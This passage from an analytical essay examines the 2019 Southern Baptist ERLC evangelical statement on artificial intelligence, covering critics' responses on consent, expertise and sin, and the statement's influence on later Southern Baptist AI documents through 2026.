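Carter wrote that general AI did not exist "outside the realm of science fiction", which was true in April 2019. Thacker, the statement's main drafter, made the same distinction between narrow and general AI in an interview with NC Family about the statement, and he also described general AI as something found in science-fiction novels and films.

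The claim no longer holds up well. As of late 2026, a single commercial model can write software, interpret pictures, hold a long conversation and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Under Carter's phrase "many or all", today's models count as general AI if performing many of the intellectual tasks people can do is enough, but not if they must perform all of them, because they still fail at some things most people find easy. Carter did not need to choose between the two standards in 2019, because no machine came close to meeting either.

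Carter's other test, that narrow AI cannot understand context, does not settle whether current models are narrow, because they keep track of a long exchange and adjust their answers to it. If that does not count as real understanding, the test is about what happens inside the machine rather than which tasks it can perform. Carter also counts several AI functions strung together as narrow, but this does not settle the question either, since one model now performs many functions.

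Some Southern Baptists still use the old division between narrow and general AI. *Cultivating Wisdom for the Age of AI*, a guide from the denomination's North American Mission Board, classes every AI system ever built as narrow, from software that adjusts the heating in a house to generative AI. This leaves general AI in the future, but the narrow category becomes so broad that readers can learn very little from it about what a system can do.

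Evangel Magazine reprinted Carter's article under his name in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The magazine changed "Last week" to "Recently" and no longer described Moore as president of the ERLC, which he had left. It kept the misspelling of Moor's name, the report that Facebook had "recently" been sued, and the sentence about science fiction.

No later article by Carter on the statement was found, nor any by him on AI since 2023, but one may exist, since he has written a great deal for The Gospel Coalition. *Providence* magazine lists *Christians Need Responsible Thinking on Artificial Intelligence* under a tag with his name, but the one-line summary, a call for realism about a mostly beneficial technology, does not show whether the piece is a reply to him.

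## How others judged the statement and what followed it

Most of the people reporters asked about the statement in April 2019 welcomed it, though several also had a complaint. In Christianity Today, David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of AI and Faith, called it "a pioneering move". He thought it gave Christians an early claim to a place in debates on AI ethics. He also liked that the signers reasoned from settled beliefs, whereas he thought Facebook and Google lurched from case to case.

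Taylor Barkley of the Charles Koch Institute praised part of the statement, but his approach to new technology differs from the signers'. He told Religion News Service that he "couldn't agree more" with their call to develop technology that relieves suffering. Barkley favours "permissionless innovation", the view that inventors should not need approval before they try something new, and he said people should deal with concerns as they arise. In their preamble, however, the signers want the church to engage with AI before its effects arrive, and in Article 11 they say that the people who develop AI should not be left to decide policy on it.

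Richard Land, who led the ERLC before Moore, signed the statement and called it "an excellent starting point" in a press release from Southern Evangelical Seminary, where he was president. He also said that AI had "breached" the line between human and machine. He asked how far it could enhance people's intelligence before they became more or less than human, although Article 12 of the statement denies that AI will make anyone more or less human.

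Outside the churches, a writer in The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* mocked evangelical experts for passing on God's views about AI. In Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed*, Jay Richards praised the signers for making their theology explicit. He thought others in the debate also relied on beliefs about what a person is, but rarely examined them.

### The range of the signers

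Michael Paulus, who taught information studies at Seattle Pacific University, told Christianity Today that he wished the statement were "more diverse and inclusive, theologically as well as technologically". He still considered it a constructive first step.

Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical who uses machine learning to study drug toxicity and which kidneys surgeons can safely transplant, was harsher a month later in The Wall Street Journal (2019). He compared the statement with the Lausanne Covenant of 1974, a declaration in a similar format that 2,300 delegates from 150 countries adopted after an open drafting process. The ERLC's signers were mostly conservative American Protestants, which he thought explained why they included just war and traditional marriage, topics that seemed to him to have little to do with AI.

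Thacker answered the theological part of this complaint in his review for AI and Faith nine months after the launch. He wrote that the drafters had deliberately kept the statement narrow because they wanted to add one perspective to a wider conversation. He was glad that people who disagreed with some of the articles hoped to use the statement as a starting point for their own.

That is a fair reply to anyone who wanted a statement for all Christians. It does not explain the shortage of technical people, since an evangelical computer scientist could have shared the drafters' theology. Swamidass wrote that almost none of the signers had expertise in AI, and a contributor to *The "Evangelical" Statement on AI* saw no sign of a computer scientist among them. The contributor slightly overstated the problem, because Albert Erisman, whom the ERLC listed as president of an ethics institute, had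 spent 32 years at Boeing, the last ten directing its research in computing and mathematics.

Jonathan Bartlett offered a different defence in Mind Matters. He agreed that expertise "would be nice" but thought the signers could do without it because they had written almost nothing about AI technology. In his view, they were restating what Christians have always believed about people and machines. This defence works for Articles 1 and 12 but is less convincing for the articles on bias, privacy and war, in which the signers tell people how to design systems, collect data and supervise weapons.

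### Consent and other practical questions

Swamidass's best example of what the signers missed is consent. In Article 8 they call informed consent "requisite" for collecting personal data. But Swamidass pointed out that researchers can ethically do without it in many cases, and that a rule with no exceptions would obstruct medical research like his own. For example, a team searching the old records of 100,000 patients for a drug's side effects could not realistically ask each patient for consent.

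Neither Bartlett nor Thacker replied to this. Article 8 mentions no exceptions, so a reader who read it literally would have to oppose the study. A signer could still argue that the usual principles of medical ethics, which Article 4 endorses, allow exceptions.

Brenner criticized the statement more generally, finding it "strong in theology and theory" but weaker on the practical problems that new technology raises. Thacker answered that the drafters had kept it short and wanted it to last, so they could not address every issue. He gave the same reason for including articles on sexuality and the image of God, which some readers had questioned. Tripp Parker, the Amazon engineer who reviewed a draft, saw the restraint as a strength and praised the drafters for "staying in [their] lane".

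Brevity is a reasonable excuse for leaving out a topic, but a poor one for the wording on consent, which a few more words would have fixed. The drafters also found room for an article on sexuality, an issue Thacker conceded was not yet pressing.

Swamidass and Thacker disagreed more deeply about whether AI raises new questions. Swamidass wanted theologians to start with open questions, such as whether a computer could have a mind and how engineers would know if they had built one. He worried that the signers, by writing that "God alone has the power to create life", had declared artificial minds either impossible or immoral. Swamidass (2019), in *Bring The Questions of Artificial Intelligence*, quoted a colleague, Jordan Mantha, who feared that Christians would produce superficial theology if they responded before engaging with the science.

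Thacker held that AI only puts "age-old questions" in a new light. If he is right, the church already has most of the answers it needs, and theologians can set them out before the technology develops further. His view is more plausible for questions about human worth than for questions about artificial minds. Christians have long argued about what gives people their worth, but they have had little reason to ask what evidence would show that a machine was conscious.

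### Sin and a positive vision

Parker told Christianity Today that the statement was "anemic" on how sin affects the development of AI, and that he wanted a more positive account of what AI could do for society. The first complaint is sound. In Article 2, the signers acknowledge the Fall, the entry of sin into the world, in half a sentence before turning to the good that technology can do. The second is only partly fair, since they mention better medicine and the relief of suffering but give few details.

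A longer paper that Parker published with Erisman two months later shows what he thought was missing. Erisman and Parker (2019) do not discuss the statement in *Artificial Intelligence*. They start from Genesis 3, where God tells Adam that the ground will produce "thorns and thistles", and look for the equivalent in software. Some designers have bad motives. Honest designers make mistakes, or build a good product that somebody else misuses, as when a bank robber escapes in a reliable car. Users may also trust a system so much that they stop thinking.

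They also explain how a system can go wrong when nobody intends harm. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing in it. They compare the larger problem to Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the workshop because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron without telling it to keep the floor dry. The signers ask people to use AI in accordance with God's will but do not consider how hard it may be to make a system do what its designers want.

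The paper is also more concrete than the statement on work and privacy. Erisman and Parker note that about three million Americans drive for a living, and that retraining a lorry driver as a physical therapist is much harder than moving a tool repairer into a tool factory. They also explain that developers have an incentive to collect as much data as possible because more data improves their predictions. The signers condemn the abuse of data in Article 8 but don't discuss why companies want so much of it.

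The two men base their positive vision on Jeremiah's letter telling the Jewish exiles in Babylon to settle there and work for the city's good. They want Christians to help build AI that heals the sick and makes cars safer, and not only to object. This gives a Christian engineer a reason to stay in the industry but little guidance on what to build first.

Thacker's review does not respond to either of Parker's complaints, or to Benek's about automation.

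### The resolution, the guide and the Brentwood Statement

Southern Baptists have since produced three more national documents on AI. In June 2023, messengers, the representatives churches send to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting, adopted *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* in New Orleans. The ERLC released its church guide, *The Work of Our Hands*, in September 2025. In June 2026, Lifeway, the denomination's publishing house, issued the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry*, which sets out seven principles for ministers who use AI.

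Waggoner (2026), in *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings with AI in Christian ministry*, reports that pastors, professors and denominational staff met in Brentwood, Tennessee, on 10 April 2026 to write the text, with Thacker again as the main drafter. According to a headline on the ERLC's *Our use of AI and tech as God’s image-bearers*, the agency signed it. The headline also names Thacker and Evan Lenow, the ERLC's president. The document has no list of signatories, but it includes thanks to both men and the heads of all six Southern Baptist seminaries for their "cooperation and support".

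All three documents keep the image of God as their foundation and are clearer about it than the 2019 statement was. The messengers reject ideas of humanity grounded in abilities "rather than in divinely granted ontological status", the position Thacker defended at length a year later. The Brentwood Statement says that people's rational, relational and representative capacities are ways in which the image appears, and that everyone has the image regardless of ability. The messengers also gave the Fall its own clause, which partly answers Parker's first complaint, though there is no sign that they had it in mind.

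The later documents cover less about work than the 2019 statement. The messengers repeat that people's value does not depend on what they contribute, and they criticise companies that pursue profit and efficiency at the expense of dignity. They leave out the church's duty to people who lose their jobs and the warning against a life of leisure. The ERLC's guide consists largely of twelve practical scenarios, none of which involves someone who has lost a job. In one, a business executive, a communications professional and a school principal feel pressed to bring AI into their workplaces. The ERLC advises them to talk openly with their employers and to ask whether they should use a tool, as well as whether they can. Elsewhere it warns pastors that an AI assistant might take over tasks a volunteer would have liked to do. The Brentwood Statement's discussion of work is mostly about ministers,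 who may use AI to help with a sermon but may not leave counselling or discipleship to it.

The resolution and the Brentwood Statement do not mention war, and the guide covers it only in a word in the foreword and in the 2019 text, included as an appendix. Article 10 of the 2019 statement, with its loose requirement of "oversight or review", is therefore still the most detailed guidance on military AI in any of the four documents.

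The resolution omits privacy, but the other two documents return to it in less depth. In one of the guide's scenarios, church software supplements the details visitors write on a welcome card with information from outside sources. The ERLC tells the church not to use these features, because the visitors did not agree to them and data is hard to remove from a system once it has been trained on it. This is the sort of practical advice that Brenner had found lacking. The Brentwood drafters similarly warn ministers against uploading members' personal data to public AI systems.

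Neither document covers what governments may do with data, a central topic of Article 8. The Brentwood drafters also repeat that consent is "requisite", again without the exception for research that Swamidass had asked for seven years earlier. The omission matters less in a document for ministers, since few churches run medical studies.

### Attention and influence

Thacker himself counted more than 80 mentions of the statement in major media outlets and said it was among the ERLC's most popular content that year. He had also heard of "numerous" professors, at religious and secular universities, who assigned it in courses on ethics, theology and computer science. He did not list the outlets or name a course, and a single news agency story can account for many mentions.

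Smeltzer (2022) devoted one chapter of an honours thesis at Baylor University to the statement and another to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a declaration that the Vatican backed in 2020. In a Croatian evangelical journal, Balint-Feudvarski (2023) recommended the statement as a framework for further thought. These independent academic works show that people took the statement seriously, but not that anyone acted differently because of it.

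The 2023 resolution is the best evidence of the statement's influence. The messengers quote the statement by name, and they borrow from its preamble without attribution when they urge Christians to engage with AI before it has "already affected our churches and communities". The statement clearly shaped the wording, but it probably did not prompt the decision to act. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and Kristen Ferguson, vice chair of the committee that presented the resolution, told Baptist Press (2023) that the growing use of AI had moved the group to go ahead.

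Land explained in The Christian Post (2023) that Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) resolutions bind no Southern Baptist person or institution, though they are a serious sign of what the denomination thinks. Alford (2023), in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence*, reported that the ERLC's president at the time, Brent Leatherwood, called the resolution the cornerstone of the agency's advocacy on AI. The 2019 statement may therefore have reached lawmakers indirectly, through the ERLC's lobbyists, but Leatherwood was describing what the agency would argue, not a law it had helped to pass.

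The guide and the Brentwood Statement are weaker evidence of the 2019 statement's influence than they appear. Both cite it as groundwork, but the ERLC wrote the guide, and Thacker was the main drafter of both the 2019 and 2026 statements. Some of the continuity therefore comes from the same people repeating their views.

There is even less evidence about ordinary congregations. According to Waggoner, a 2026 survey of American Protestant pastors found that 10% used AI regularly and 32% were experimenting with it, while 18% deliberately avoided it and 20% ignored it. Among churchgoers, 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. These figures don't show whether any of the pastors or churchgoers had heard of the statement.

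State conventions have taken up the subject too. In November 2026 Alabama Baptists adopted a resolution affirming that "no machine bears the image of God" (Yaffee, *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, 2026). They asked elected leaders to make sure that AI does not develop faster than people can "understand, test, and govern" it, a concern the 2019 signers had not raised. The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026) adds that they warned of job losses, which the national resolution had not mentioned. The resolution's ideas resemble the statement's, but Alabama Baptists could have taken them directly from Genesis and the news.

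The only evidence of the statement's effect on companies is Thacker's report that employees of large technology firms told him it had started conversations on their teams. He does not name the firms or identify any product that changed as a result.
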